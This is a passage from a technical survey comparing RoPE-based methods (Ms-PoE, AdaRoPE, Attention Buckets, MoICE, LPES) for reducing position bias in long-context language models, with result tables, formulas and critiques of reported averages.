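| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 2.5 |

At a factor of 0.5, which doubles every distance, the model does far better with the last document than with the first. At 2.5, it does slightly better with the first. The three drifts of Herasimchyk and colleagues would suggest this shift, since a weaker recency preference leaves more influence to early tokens. Something besides fractions must also do harm, because the mean fell by almost 4 points at 0.5 even though doubling a whole number gives another whole number.

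The gap shrinks steadily as the factor rises, but mostly because accuracy falls for the first and last documents. At a factor of 2.5, accuracy is 4.5 points lower than it was originally for the first document and 7.8 points lower for the last, with no improvement for the fifth. Only the factor of 1.5 raised mean accuracy, by one point.

That point is within sampling error. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although testing both versions of the model on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Some rows may use fewer questions. If 500 questions are each marked right or wrong, every score must be a multiple of 0.2 points, so 61.5% is impossible. All the scores for factors of 0.5, 2 and 2.5 are multiples of half a point, which suggests a smaller sample, perhaps 200 questions, with a standard error of about 3.4 points.

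Zhang and colleagues see another difficulty in choosing a single factor. A factor that helps with early documents can hurt with late ones, and a user does not know in advance where the answer will be.

### How Ms-PoE assigns the factors

Zhang and colleagues then moved the answer document within the prompt and plotted the attention from the prompt's last token in Vicuna-7B. In some heads, such as the eighth in layer 15, the peak of attention moved with the document. In others, such as the twelfth in the same layer, attention stayed on the beginning and end of the prompt wherever the document was. They call the first kind "position-aware" and reason that these heads already work, so a method should change them as little as possible. The remaining heads can benefit more from compression and are harmed less by unfamiliar positions.

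Ms-PoE turns this idea into a procedure that runs layer by layer while the model processes the prompt:

1. For each head, compute the attention weights $A_1, \dots, A_l$ from the last token to all $l$ tokens of the prompt.
2. Compute the head's position-awareness score, which is the fraction of tokens whose weight is at least three times the average:
$$S = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\!\left[A_i \ge 3 \cdot \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} A_j\right].$$
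The weights sum to one, so the threshold is simply $3/l$.
3. Sort the layer's $n$ heads from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Give the head in place $i$ of this ranking the scaling factor
$$r_i = 1.2 + (i-1)\,\frac{1.8-1.2}{n-1}.$$
5. Compute the layer's attention with these factors, and keep them fixed while the model writes its answer.

In a layer with 32 heads, the factors rise in steps of about 0.02. Each head's factor depends on the prompt, so it can be 1.3 for one prompt and 1.6 for another. Zhang and colleagues say the method adds no overhead, but *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) counts the repeated attention computation as a source of delay.

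In an invented example, a layer has four heads and the prompt has 20 tokens. The average weight is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.15.

| Head | Attention from the last token | Tokens above the threshold | Score | Factor | 3,000 tokens back becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 on each of four words in one document, the rest spread evenly | 4 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2,500 |
| B | 0.5 on the first token, 0.3 on the last, the rest spread evenly | 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2,143 |
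| C | 0.9 on the previous token, the rest spread evenly | 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1,875 |
| D | 0.05 on every token | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1,667 |

Head A behaves like the position-aware heads in the plots and, as intended, gets the mildest compression. Head B, which attends to the two ends of the input, gets stronger compression.

The example also shows a weakness in the score, which counts tokens regardless of where they are or whether they matter. Head A would score the same if its four tokens were punctuation marks. A head that put nearly all its attention on the one token that held the answer would score as low as head C. Head C is a previous-token head, the kind that depends most on exact short distances, and compressing positions by a factor of 1.6 is enough to shift its peak to the wrong token. The score is an easily computed proxy, and only measured accuracy can show whether it is a good one.

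### Results on models from 2023

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the answer in five of the ten places, one at a time. They compared Ms-PoE with a uniform factor of 1.5, the average of the factors Ms-PoE uses. They also compared it with Self-Extend, which keeps exact positions for the nearest tokens (here 1,024) and lets more distant tokens share positions in pairs. The figures are Vicuna-7B's accuracies in percent.

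| Ten documents | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 10th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 61.1 | 7.4 |
| Uniform factor of 1.5 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 5.2 |
| Self-Extend | 64.7 | 63.7 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 4.9 |
| Ms-PoE | 65.6 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 65.0 | 4.2 |

Ms-PoE raised mean accuracy by 3.9 points and improved accuracy at every position, so the smaller gap does not come from losses at the ends. The largest gains were at the fifth and seventh positions, at 5.6 and 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap shrank by about 2 to 4 points across the tested models.

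The effect was much larger in key-value retrieval with 50 pairs.

| 50 pairs | 1st | 15th | 30th | 40th | 50th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.0 | 25.8 | 8.0 | 25.4 | 30.0 | 36.2 |
| Uniform factor of 1.5 | 96.4 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 57.8 | 71.3 |
| Self-Extend | 88.6 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 59.4 | 42.0 | 66.0 |
| Ms-PoE | 97.0 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 57.8 | 80.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 67.6 for the uniform factor, but the five scores beside it average 71.3, so one of the numbers must be wrong. With either mean, a single factor for all heads delivers more than 70% of the gain in this task, compared with only a third in question answering. Choosing factors by head seems to matter more when the model has to understand the text than when it only has to match a random string.

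Zhang and colleagues also tested six models on seven tasks from ZeroSCROLLS, a long-document benchmark that includes summarization, question answering and reordering shuffled book summaries. The average score rose for every model.

| Model | Unchanged | Ms-PoE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.0 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 14.5 | 15.4 | 0.9 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 16.5 | 19.1 | 2.6 |
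| StableBeluga-13B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 15.0 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| Vicuna-7B-16K | 21.6 | 24.9 | 3.3 |

The gains are uneven across tasks. About two thirds of Vicuna-7B's improvement comes from two of the seven tasks, answering questions about scientific papers and ordering. The benchmark does not vary the position of the relevant information, so the gains could reflect either less position bias or a more general benefit. For example, if some documents were close to a model's maximum input length, the model could have benefited from better handling of long inputs, the original purpose of position interpolation.

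### Sensitivity to the order of heads and the range of factors

If Ms-PoE works because of its position-awareness score, the same factors should help less when they are assigned to heads in another way. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B with ten documents, keeping the range at 1.2 to 1.8. The means here cover only the first, fifth and tenth positions, so the unchanged model's mean is 62.1 instead of 61.1.

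| How heads get their factors | 1st | 5th | 10th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 62.1 |
| At random | 64.5 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| In the heads' original order | 60.5 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| By entropy | 63.5 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| By position-awareness score | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

Only the position-awareness score produced a clear gain. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and heads with higher entropy got factors closer to 1. Ranking heads by entropy barely changed the model's performance.

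Comparing the random and original orders makes this result harder to interpret. A head's number within its layer has no obvious connection to what the head does, so the original order is also arbitrary. Yet the two orders differ by 3.9 points, more than the 3.2 points that the position-awareness score adds to the unchanged model. Either accuracy depends strongly on which heads get the large factors, or the test is noisy. Noise is possible because the three rejected orderings' scores are again all multiples of half a point. Repeating the random assignment many times would show how often a random order reaches 65.3.

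The choice of range matters just as much. In each of the following settings the factors average 1.5, and only their spread changes.

| Range of factors | 1.5 for all heads | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1 to 2 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 63.1 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

Widening the range from 1.2–1.8 to 1–2 turns a gain of 3.2 points into a loss of 1.8. The reasoning behind Ms-PoE does not predict this. With the wider range, the most position-aware head keeps its original positions and the heads ranked just below it nearly keep theirs, so the heads that Ms-PoE assumes matter most are changed less than before. If the drop is real, it must come mainly from the heads with low position-awareness scores, which get factors of up to 2. Those heads would then matter more than the method assumes, and previous-token heads are plausible candidates.

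This sensitivity makes it risky to use the same factors on another model. Zhang and colleagues chose the range of 1.2 to 1.8 using Vicuna-7B's results on the ten-document test, so the gain reported in that setting is probably somewhat optimistic. The ZeroSCROLLS results are better evidence of transfer, since the same factors helped all six models. But all six belong to the Llama family, and so have nearly the same architecture and rotary settings. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that the default factors reduced key-value accuracy to zero on Gemma-1.1-7B, which is outside that family.

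In principle, newer models also have less to gain from compression. Llama 3 has a larger RoPE base than Llama 2, so its slowest pair turns about 47 times more slowly. Training has therefore already adapted Llama 3 to far more stretching of the slow pairs than a factor of 1.8 could add. The fastest pair still turns one radian per token, so compression would harm short distances as much as before. This is an inference from the formulas, not a measurement. Anyone applying Ms-PoE to a new model would have to search for the compression range again, using prompts in which the location of the answer is known.

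### Learning the rotation of each head

There is better evidence for treating heads differently than for the particular score in Ms-PoE. Heads use fast pairs to attend by position and, as Barbero and colleagues also found, slow pairs to attend by meaning. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that a single head's attention cannot follow both position and content. Its experiments controlled how accurately small models solved each kind of task by restricting which rotation speeds the heads could use. Applying the same compression factor to all heads therefore changes two different mechanisms.

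In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use training to set a separate rotation speed for every pair of entries in each head, whereas Ms-PoE uses one factor for the whole head. To show why heads need separate speeds, they trained a network with one layer and one head to detect whether a marked token lay inside a window of a given width. The head relied on fast-rotating pairs when the window was one token wide, and came to rely on slow-rotating ones as they widened it to 512 tokens.

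They also prove a limit for this task. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average speed of the pairs, weighted by how much each contributes to the score, and let $g$ be the number of tokens at each edge of the window over which attention may fall from high to low. Then

$$\bar\theta \;\ge\; \frac{C}{g+1},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the window. A sharp edge requires fast rotation. Dividing all positions by $r$ divides $\bar\theta$ by $r$ as well, so it can push a finely tuned head below the limit while a head that surveys broad regions stays above it.

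AdaRoPE also learns how strongly each head should concentrate its attention as the input grows. A longer input contains more irrelevant tokens, and together they draw weight away from the relevant one. AdaRoPE counters this by multiplying the scores of head $h$ by

$$\frac{(\ln(1+x))^{\gamma_h}}{\tau_h},$$

where $x$ is the length of the input divided by a reference length, or 1 if the input is shorter than the reference, and $\tau_h$ and $\gamma_h$ are learned. Larger scores make the softmax more selective. With a reference length of 8,192 tokens and an input of 65,536, a head with $\gamma_h = 0.371$ multiplies its scores by 53% more than it would at the reference length. A head with $\gamma_h = 0.019$ multiplies them by only 2% more. Wang and colleagues observed both values in trained heads. The first head kept its attention on a few tokens at every length, while the second spread its attention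 more widely as the input grew.

They describe such differences by the effective length of a head's attention, $1/\sum_i A_i^2$, which is 1 when all the weight is on one token and equals the number of tokens when the weight is spread evenly. In Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer had an effective length of several hundred tokens that grew with the input, while a head in layer 29 stayed between 1 and 2. In the four-head example above, heads C and D have effective lengths of 1.2 and 20. Ms-PoE ranks them next to each other at the bottom and compresses both strongly, although C is the most focused head in the layer and D is the least.

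In four models trained from scratch, with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, AdaRoPE raised average accuracy on seven standard short-text tests by a modest 0.9 points over ordinary RoPE. The gains were larger when Wang and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They froze the model's weights and trained only the rotation speeds and the two scaling parameters, using 100 samples from books. They measured these gains on RULER, a set of artificial long-input tasks, against YaRN, which adjusts the rotation in the same way in all heads.

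| Average RULER score of Llama-3-8B | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| YaRN | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

At the original context length, AdaRoPE's score barely fell, while YaRN's fell by 6.6 points. AdaRoPE's advantage at 64,000 tokens shrank from 39 points to 7.5 when the researchers also fine-tuned the models' weights. Fine-tuning can therefore provide much of the benefit of head-specific rotations.

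In SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, learning the speeds helped only when heads could have different ones. When Wang and colleagues made all heads share the learned speeds, the score at 64,000 tokens fell from 15.8 to 10.7, below the 13.1 that the model reached with YaRN's fixed speeds and learned scaling.

The learned rotations also differ in form from those of Ms-PoE. In the head that mattered most for retrieval in a smaller SmolLM2 model, training sped up some of the moderately fast pairs and slowed others, which a single factor cannot do. Resetting one head at a time to its starting values made no difference for most heads, but it made a noticeable difference for a few, including this one. A ranking that misjudges even a handful of heads could therefore hurt performance considerably, which is one possible reason for Ms-PoE's sensitivity.

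None of this shows that AdaRoPE reduces position bias. Wang and colleagues report average RULER scores for each input length and how well the model predicts tokens at each point in a text, but not how accuracy changes as the relevant passage moves. They placed facts at ten depths in long inputs, but only to identify retrieval heads. A higher average at 64,000 tokens could come from better use of the middle of the input or of its two ends. Reporting the same RULER scores by the depth of the relevant passage would show which.

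## Is it better to combine several rotary encodings or to search for one factor per layer?

Ms-PoE uses a fixed rule to choose one rotary encoding for each attention head. Attention Buckets and MoICE instead compute attention with several encodings and merge the results, so they don't rely on any single encoding being right. Layer-specific scaling searches beforehand for one factor per layer, using example questions. The argument for merging starts from the fact that RoPE scores oscillate with distance.

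### Attention waves

*Fortify the Shortest Stave in Attention* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2023) calls the oscillation of RoPE scores the attention waveform, and later papers use the term attention waves. A trough is a distance at which the score is lower than at distances on either side, so a document there may get less attention than it would slightly nearer or farther away.

Changing the RoPE base changes the rotation speeds and so moves the troughs. In the four-pair example used earlier for long-term decay, a base of 10,000 turned the second pair by 0.1 radians per token. With a base of 20,000 the four pairs turn by 1, 0.084, 0.0071 and 0.0006. The sum of the four cosines, which can be at most 4, is then:

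| Distance in tokens | 126 | 157 | 188 | 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 10,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 | 2.56 | 0.38 |
| Base of 20,000 | 2.18 | 3.24 | 1.12 | 2.94 |

The fastest pair completes almost a whole number of turns at all four distances, so the slower pairs cause most of the differences. At a distance of 157 tokens, the second pair completes two and a half turns with the smaller base and contributes −1. With the larger base, it completes 2.1 turns and contributes 0.80. A document at that distance is therefore in a trough for the smaller base but near a peak for the larger one. The higher of the two scores is at least 2.56 at all four distances.

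Dividing positions by a scaling factor moves the troughs too. With a base of 10,000 and a factor of 1.25, a distance of 157 tokens becomes 125.6, where the score is 3.30.

Chen, Lv and colleagues tested whether troughs affect accuracy in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave the model 40 or 50 key-value pairs and placed the wanted pair at the peak nearest the middle of the prompt, then at the nearest trough. Padding kept the prompt length constant. They repeated the test with five bases, without retraining the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

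| RoPE base | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs, peak | 79.8 | 96.6 | 85.2 | 70.8 | 62.2 |
| 40 pairs, trough | 76.8 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| 50 pairs, peak | 47.6 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 51.8 |
| 50 pairs, trough | 44.0 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 24.4 |

Scores were higher at the peak than at the trough in all ten comparisons, as the hypothesis predicts, but the median difference was only 2.6 points. The choice of base matters far more. With 50 pairs, raising it from 10,000 to 20,000 added 35 points at the peak and 36 at the trough. A larger base also makes the slow dimension pairs rotate even more slowly, which weakens long-term decay. This weaker decay may explain more of the improvement than the position of the troughs.

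Chen, Lv and colleagues also simplified their prediction of the troughs by assuming queries and keys whose entries all equal 1. In a trained head, each pair of dimensions has its own strength and starting angle between query and key, and *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that the favoured position depends on both. Different heads can therefore have troughs in different places. The oscillation does not depend on the all-ones assumption. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) proves that RoPE's average preference for some distances over others keeps oscillating at very long range, under conditions it checked in a trained 7-billion-parameter model.

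### Attention Buckets

Chen, Lv and colleagues named their method after a wooden bucket with staves of unequal length, which leaks at the shortest one. The method works as follows:

1. Copy the prompt once for each RoPE base and run the model on all copies in parallel.
2. For copy $j$, record the confidence $c_j$, the highest probability that the model gives to any next token.
3. Average the predicted distributions, giving copy $j$ the weight $e^{c_j} / \sum_i e^{c_i}$.
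4. Choose the next token from the average, add it to every copy, and repeat.

The weights are meant to favor copies where the relevant passage is near a peak, because the model should be more confident in them. But confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the formula separates confident and unconfident copies only weakly, and the method is close to a plain average. If the model is completely confident in one of seven copies, that copy gets at most 31% of the weight, even if the model has almost no confidence in the others.

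A search over computed waveforms chooses the bases, without running the model. It starts with the training base and repeatedly adds the base whose peaks lie closest to the troughs of the bases already chosen, and whose troughs lie closest to their peaks. It excludes bases below the training value because they would rotate the slow pairs to angles the model did not see in training. For Llama 2, the seven-base set is 10,000, 17,500, 18,000, 19,000, 20,000, 22,500 and 25,000. A model trained with another base, such as Llama 3, needs its own set.

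Chen, Lv and colleagues tested the method mainly on ToolBench, where a model must choose and call software tools from their descriptions. With six bases, the share of requests that a fine-tuned Llama 2 model completed rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. Generating several answers and having the model select the most consistent one takes about as much computation but reached only 68.1%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Averaging the waveforms first and running the model once reduced the share to 56.0%.

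Their test on 3,610 questions, each with ten retrieved documents, suggests that merging may add little to a well-chosen base. Llama-2-7B answered 48.56% correctly with its original base, 50.28% with a single base of 20,000, and 50.31% with all seven bases merged. The other six copies therefore added 0.03 points, or about one question. Chen, Lv and colleagues argue that merging still protects against a bad choice of base, because the best base changes with the task and prompt length, as their key-value results show, and a user cannot search for it every time. The merged version does beat the average of the seven single bases, which is 49.72%. The test does not show how accuracy varied with position, because the documents were kept in the order the retrieval system returned them.

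### Learning the mixture within each head

Lin, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of In-Context Experts Enhance LLMs' Long Context Awareness*, moved the merging inside the attention heads. Their method, MoICE, runs the rest of the network only once. It computes attention weights for each base $b$ separately and then combines them:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sum_b p_b(\mathbf{q}_i)\,\alpha^{(b)}_{ij}.$$

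A small network in each head, the router, computes the proportions $p_b$ from the current token's query. If a document gets 2% of the attention with one base and 20% with another, and the router assigns them proportions of 0.7 and 0.3, the document gets 7.4% overall. The proportions can change with every token, whereas Ms-PoE keeps its factors fixed while the model writes its answer.

Lin and colleagues froze the model and trained only the routers, on 1,000 long instruction and chat samples. This took about eight minutes on four A800 GPUs. An extra term in the training loss discourages the routers from relying on a few bases. The default settings use all seven bases for every token, so the routers weight the bases rather than select a subset.

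MoICE's gain depends on the learned proportions in which it combines the bases. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 47.5% on four long-text tasks without MoICE and 50.7% with it. The average was 47.6% with equal proportions for all seven bases, 18.7% with random proportions, and 47.2% with only the router's first choice. Lin and colleagues conclude that one base per head is not enough, but the last result is weak evidence for that conclusion. The router rescales the proportions of the chosen bases to sum to one, so a single chosen base always gets a proportion of 1, and a router trained that way would get no signal about which base to choose. The base can also change from token to token, so the test does not rule out that a well-chosen fixed base would be enough.

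Lin and colleagues also tested question answering on 2,655 questions, varying the position of the answer. They used 10 documents for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The means and gaps below are calculated from their accuracies at five positions.

| Method | Llama 2 mean | Llama 2 gap | Mistral mean | Mistral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65.1 | 4.9 | 50.7 | 11.4 |
| Ms-PoE | 64.3 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 11.5 |
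| Attention Buckets | 65.2 | 3.2 | 50.8 | 11.5 |
| MoICE | 65.5 | 2.2 | 53.3 | 12.5 |

On Llama 2, MoICE more than halved the gap but raised mean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy at the last position fell from 67.5% to 65.8%. On Mistral, the mean rose by 2.6 points, but the gap grew because accuracy rose by 3.4 points at the first position and fell by 1.5 at the last. Attention Buckets barely changed either model's mean, and Ms-PoE lowered both.

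### One factor per layer

Layer-specific positional embedding scaling (LPES) returns to dividing positions by a scaling factor, with one factor for all heads in a layer. Wang, Ding and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*. In an earlier version of the work, *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025), they found that scaling early layers tends to help with the end of the prompt and scaling late layers with the beginning. Choosing a suitable factor for each layer could therefore avoid the losses at the end of the prompt that a single large factor causes.

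AdaRoPE provides some independent support. When Wang and colleagues let training set the rotation speeds, the average effective base rose with depth, so deeper layers rotated more slowly on average. LPES can capture this trend across layers but not the differences between heads within a layer.

Choosing the factors is a large search problem. A model with 32 layers and 11 allowed factors per layer (1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.0) has $11^{32} \approx 2 \times 10^{33}$ combinations. LPES therefore restricts the search to factors that lie on a smooth curve. It uses a cubic Bézier curve, which four control points $(x_k, y_k)$ define:

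$$x(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{3}{k} (1-t)^{3-k}\, t^k\, x_k, \qquad y(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{3}{k} (1-t)^{3-k}\, t^k\, y_k, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Here $x$ is depth in the network and $y$ is the scaling factor. For each layer, the method finds the $t$ at which $x(t)$ equals its depth and uses $y(t)$ as the layer's scaling factor.

Suppose a model has layers 0 to 30, and the control points are (0, 1.1), (10, 1.9), (20, 1.3) and (30, 1.5). Because the points are evenly spaced across the layers, $x(t) = 30t$, so layer 15 has $t = 0.5$ and a factor of $(1.1 + 3 \cdot 1.9 + 3 \cdot 1.3 + 1.5)/8 = 1.525$.

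| Layer | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | 1.10 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

The curve starts and ends at the outer control points. The inner ones pull it towards them, but it doesn't pass through them.

Each control point has 32 possible depths and 11 possible heights, which gives $352^4 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{10}$ combinations. That is about $10^{23}$ times fewer than without the curve, although the paper gives the reduction as $10^{20}$. The depths must also increase from one control point to the next, which leaves about $5 \times 10^8$ valid curves.

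A genetic algorithm searches these curves:

1. Start from a flat line at 1.5 and create 32 candidates by randomly shifting its control points.
2. Score each candidate on 200 examples, with the answer placed at the beginning, the middle and the end. The score is $0.2\,a_{\text{beginning}} + 0.3\,a_{\text{middle}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{end}}$, where each $a$ is an accuracy.
3. Keep 12 of the best candidates, and create 16 new ones by shifting control points and 4 by swapping a control point between two candidates.
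4. Repeat for up to 20 generations and keep the best curve.

The end has the largest weight because compression tends to come at the expense of late documents. Each new candidate requires 600 model runs, and one generation takes nearly 20 minutes on four H100 GPUs. The whole search takes 3 to 4 hours, which is consistent with the report that a search with four control points converged after nine generations.

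On Vicuna-7B, accuracy depended on the shape of the curve. The unchanged model had a mean accuracy of 59.9% in question answering. Two control points, which allow only a straight line, raised this to 60.6%, while four gave 63.6% and five gave 63.8%. Joining the four control points with straight lines gave 63.1%, so most of the gain does not depend on the Bézier formula. A search over separate factors for every layer reached only 60.2% in 20 generations, although its better candidates became smoother over time.

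Wang, Ding and colleagues also tried to learn the factors by gradient descent, but the resulting model was less accurate than the unchanged one. AdaRoPE did learn rotation speeds this way, with many more trainable parameters and a different training objective, so the failure may be specific to the set-up Wang, Ding and colleagues used.

### The head-to-head comparison

Wang, Ding and colleagues compared LPES with the older methods on Vicuna-7B, StableBeluga-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first two models were given ten documents and Qwen 20, with 500 test questions in each case. In the "single factor" rows, every layer uses the average of the LPES factors. The table gives accuracy in percent by the relative position of the answer document, with means and gaps calculated from the rows.

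| Model and method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicuna-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Unchanged | 70.4 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 59.9 | 15.0 |
| Single factor | 71.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 15.0 |
| Attention Buckets | 72.6 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 13.0 |
| Ms-PoE | 72.6 | 61.4 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 13.6 |
| MoICE | 71.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 63.3 | 11.0 |
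| LPES | 71.4 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 10.4 |
| **StableBeluga-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Unchanged | 67.8 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 62.8 | 9.0 |
| Single factor | 69.6 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Attention Buckets | 69.2 | 59.0 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 10.2 |
| Ms-PoE | 68.4 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 68.4 | 63.0 | 11.4 |
| MoICE | 67.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 8.6 |
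| LPES | 68.8 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 8.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Unchanged | 69.4 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 10.8 |
| Single factor | 68.6 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| Attention Buckets | 69.6 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 9.4 |
| Ms-PoE | 69.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 9.2 |
| MoICE | 68.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 7.4 |
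| LPES | 69.6 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 6.6 |

On Vicuna, all the methods that vary or merge encodings raised the mean by 3 to 4 points, with negligible differences between them. LPES beat Ms-PoE by 7 correct answers out of 2,500. In the 2025 version, which tested only three positions, Ms-PoE led LPES by 64.8% to 64.6%. On StableBeluga, no method gained even one point.

The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where LPES raised the mean from 63.0% to 66.4%, while the older methods reached at most 63.5%. LPES improved accuracy at every position, including by 6.6 points in the middle. It gave 73 more correct answers than MoICE out of 2,500, a lead that is hard to attribute to chance alone. The result is still worth repeating, because the case for LPES as the more accurate method for question answering depends mainly on this model. Wang, Ding and colleagues repeated the search with five different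 sets of examples and got almost the same mean each time, but they did so on Vicuna.

In key-value retrieval, the first two models searched 50 pairs and Qwen searched 150. The means and gaps cover six positions.

| Method | Vicuna mean | Vicuna gap | StableBeluga mean | StableBeluga gap | Qwen mean | Qwen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.6 | 23.6 | 54.0 | 73.6 | 95.0 | 11.2 |
| Single factor | 89.0 | 15.6 | 59.1 | 66.6 | 95.1 | 11.4 |
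| Attention Buckets | 88.0 | 34.2 | 75.0 | 45.6 | 94.9 | 10.8 |
| Ms-PoE | 83.3 | 32.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 8.8 |
| MoICE | 88.4 | 30.0 | 74.0 | 47.6 | 95.1 | 11.8 |
| LPES | 92.1 | 11.6 | 75.8 | 43.0 | 97.1 | 6.6 |

LPES has the highest mean and the smallest gap on all three models, though Attention Buckets comes within a point of its mean on StableBeluga. On Vicuna, Attention Buckets and MoICE raised the mean but lowered accuracy for the last pair from 73.4% to 65.8% and 70.0%, respectively. LPES raised it to 88.8%, which is consistent with the heavy weight its search gives to the end. A single factor provided three quarters of the LPES gain on Vicuna, but less than a quarter on StableBeluga.

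Some of the paper's averages do not match the rows they summarize. For LPES on StableBeluga, the paper gives a question-answering mean of 64.5%, but the five accuracies average 63.8%, which would cut the gain over the unchanged model from 1.7 points to 0.9. For the unchanged Vicuna in key-value retrieval, it gives 80.9%, but the six accuracies average 79.6%, which would raise the paper's headline gain from 11.2 points to 12.5. One discrepancy favors LPES and the other works against it, so they look accidental. In each case, either the average or one of the accuracies could be wrong.

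The whole comparison comes from the paper that introduced LPES, and the methods were not tuned equally. The LPES factors were searched for separately for each model and task, using 200 examples of the same kind as the test questions. Ms-PoE kept its default range, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen on Vicuna, and MoICE learns its routers from general text. Some of the advantage of LPES may therefore come from tuning to the task. However, the factors found on question answering also helped with other long-text tasks, so they did more than fit one test. In a fairer comparison, an independent group would apply the same amount of search to the range of Ms-PoE or the bases of Attention Buckets.

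### Speed and general ability

LPES has a clearer advantage in speed. Wang, Ding and colleagues measured the average time for 500 question-answering prompts with Vicuna-7B on one H100 GPU.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Relative to unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| LPES | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Ms-PoE | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| MoICE | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Attention Buckets | 3.38 | 4.76 |

LPES adds no computation because its factors are the same for every prompt, and the model only uses a different table of angles in each layer. Ms-PoE needs an extra attention computation to rank the heads, MoICE computes attention for seven bases, and Attention Buckets runs the whole model once for each base. When Lin and colleagues timed Ms-PoE and MoICE on an A800 GPU, the difference was smaller than these counts suggest. Tasks on Llama 2 took an average of 8.6 minutes with Ms-PoE and 12.4 with MoICE,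 and tasks on Mistral took 22.5 minutes with either method. MoICE used less memory on both models. On Llama 2 it used 19 GB, compared with 28 GB for Ms-PoE and 62 GB for Attention Buckets.

The search for LPES factors takes 12 to 16 GPU-hours, compared with about half a GPU-hour to train the MoICE routers. LPES is about one second faster per prompt than MoICE, so it recovers the extra search time after roughly 40,000 to 55,000 prompts of this length. A service that handles many similar prompts soon saves time overall. For occasional use, or for tasks without labelled examples, Ms-PoE is simpler to apply.

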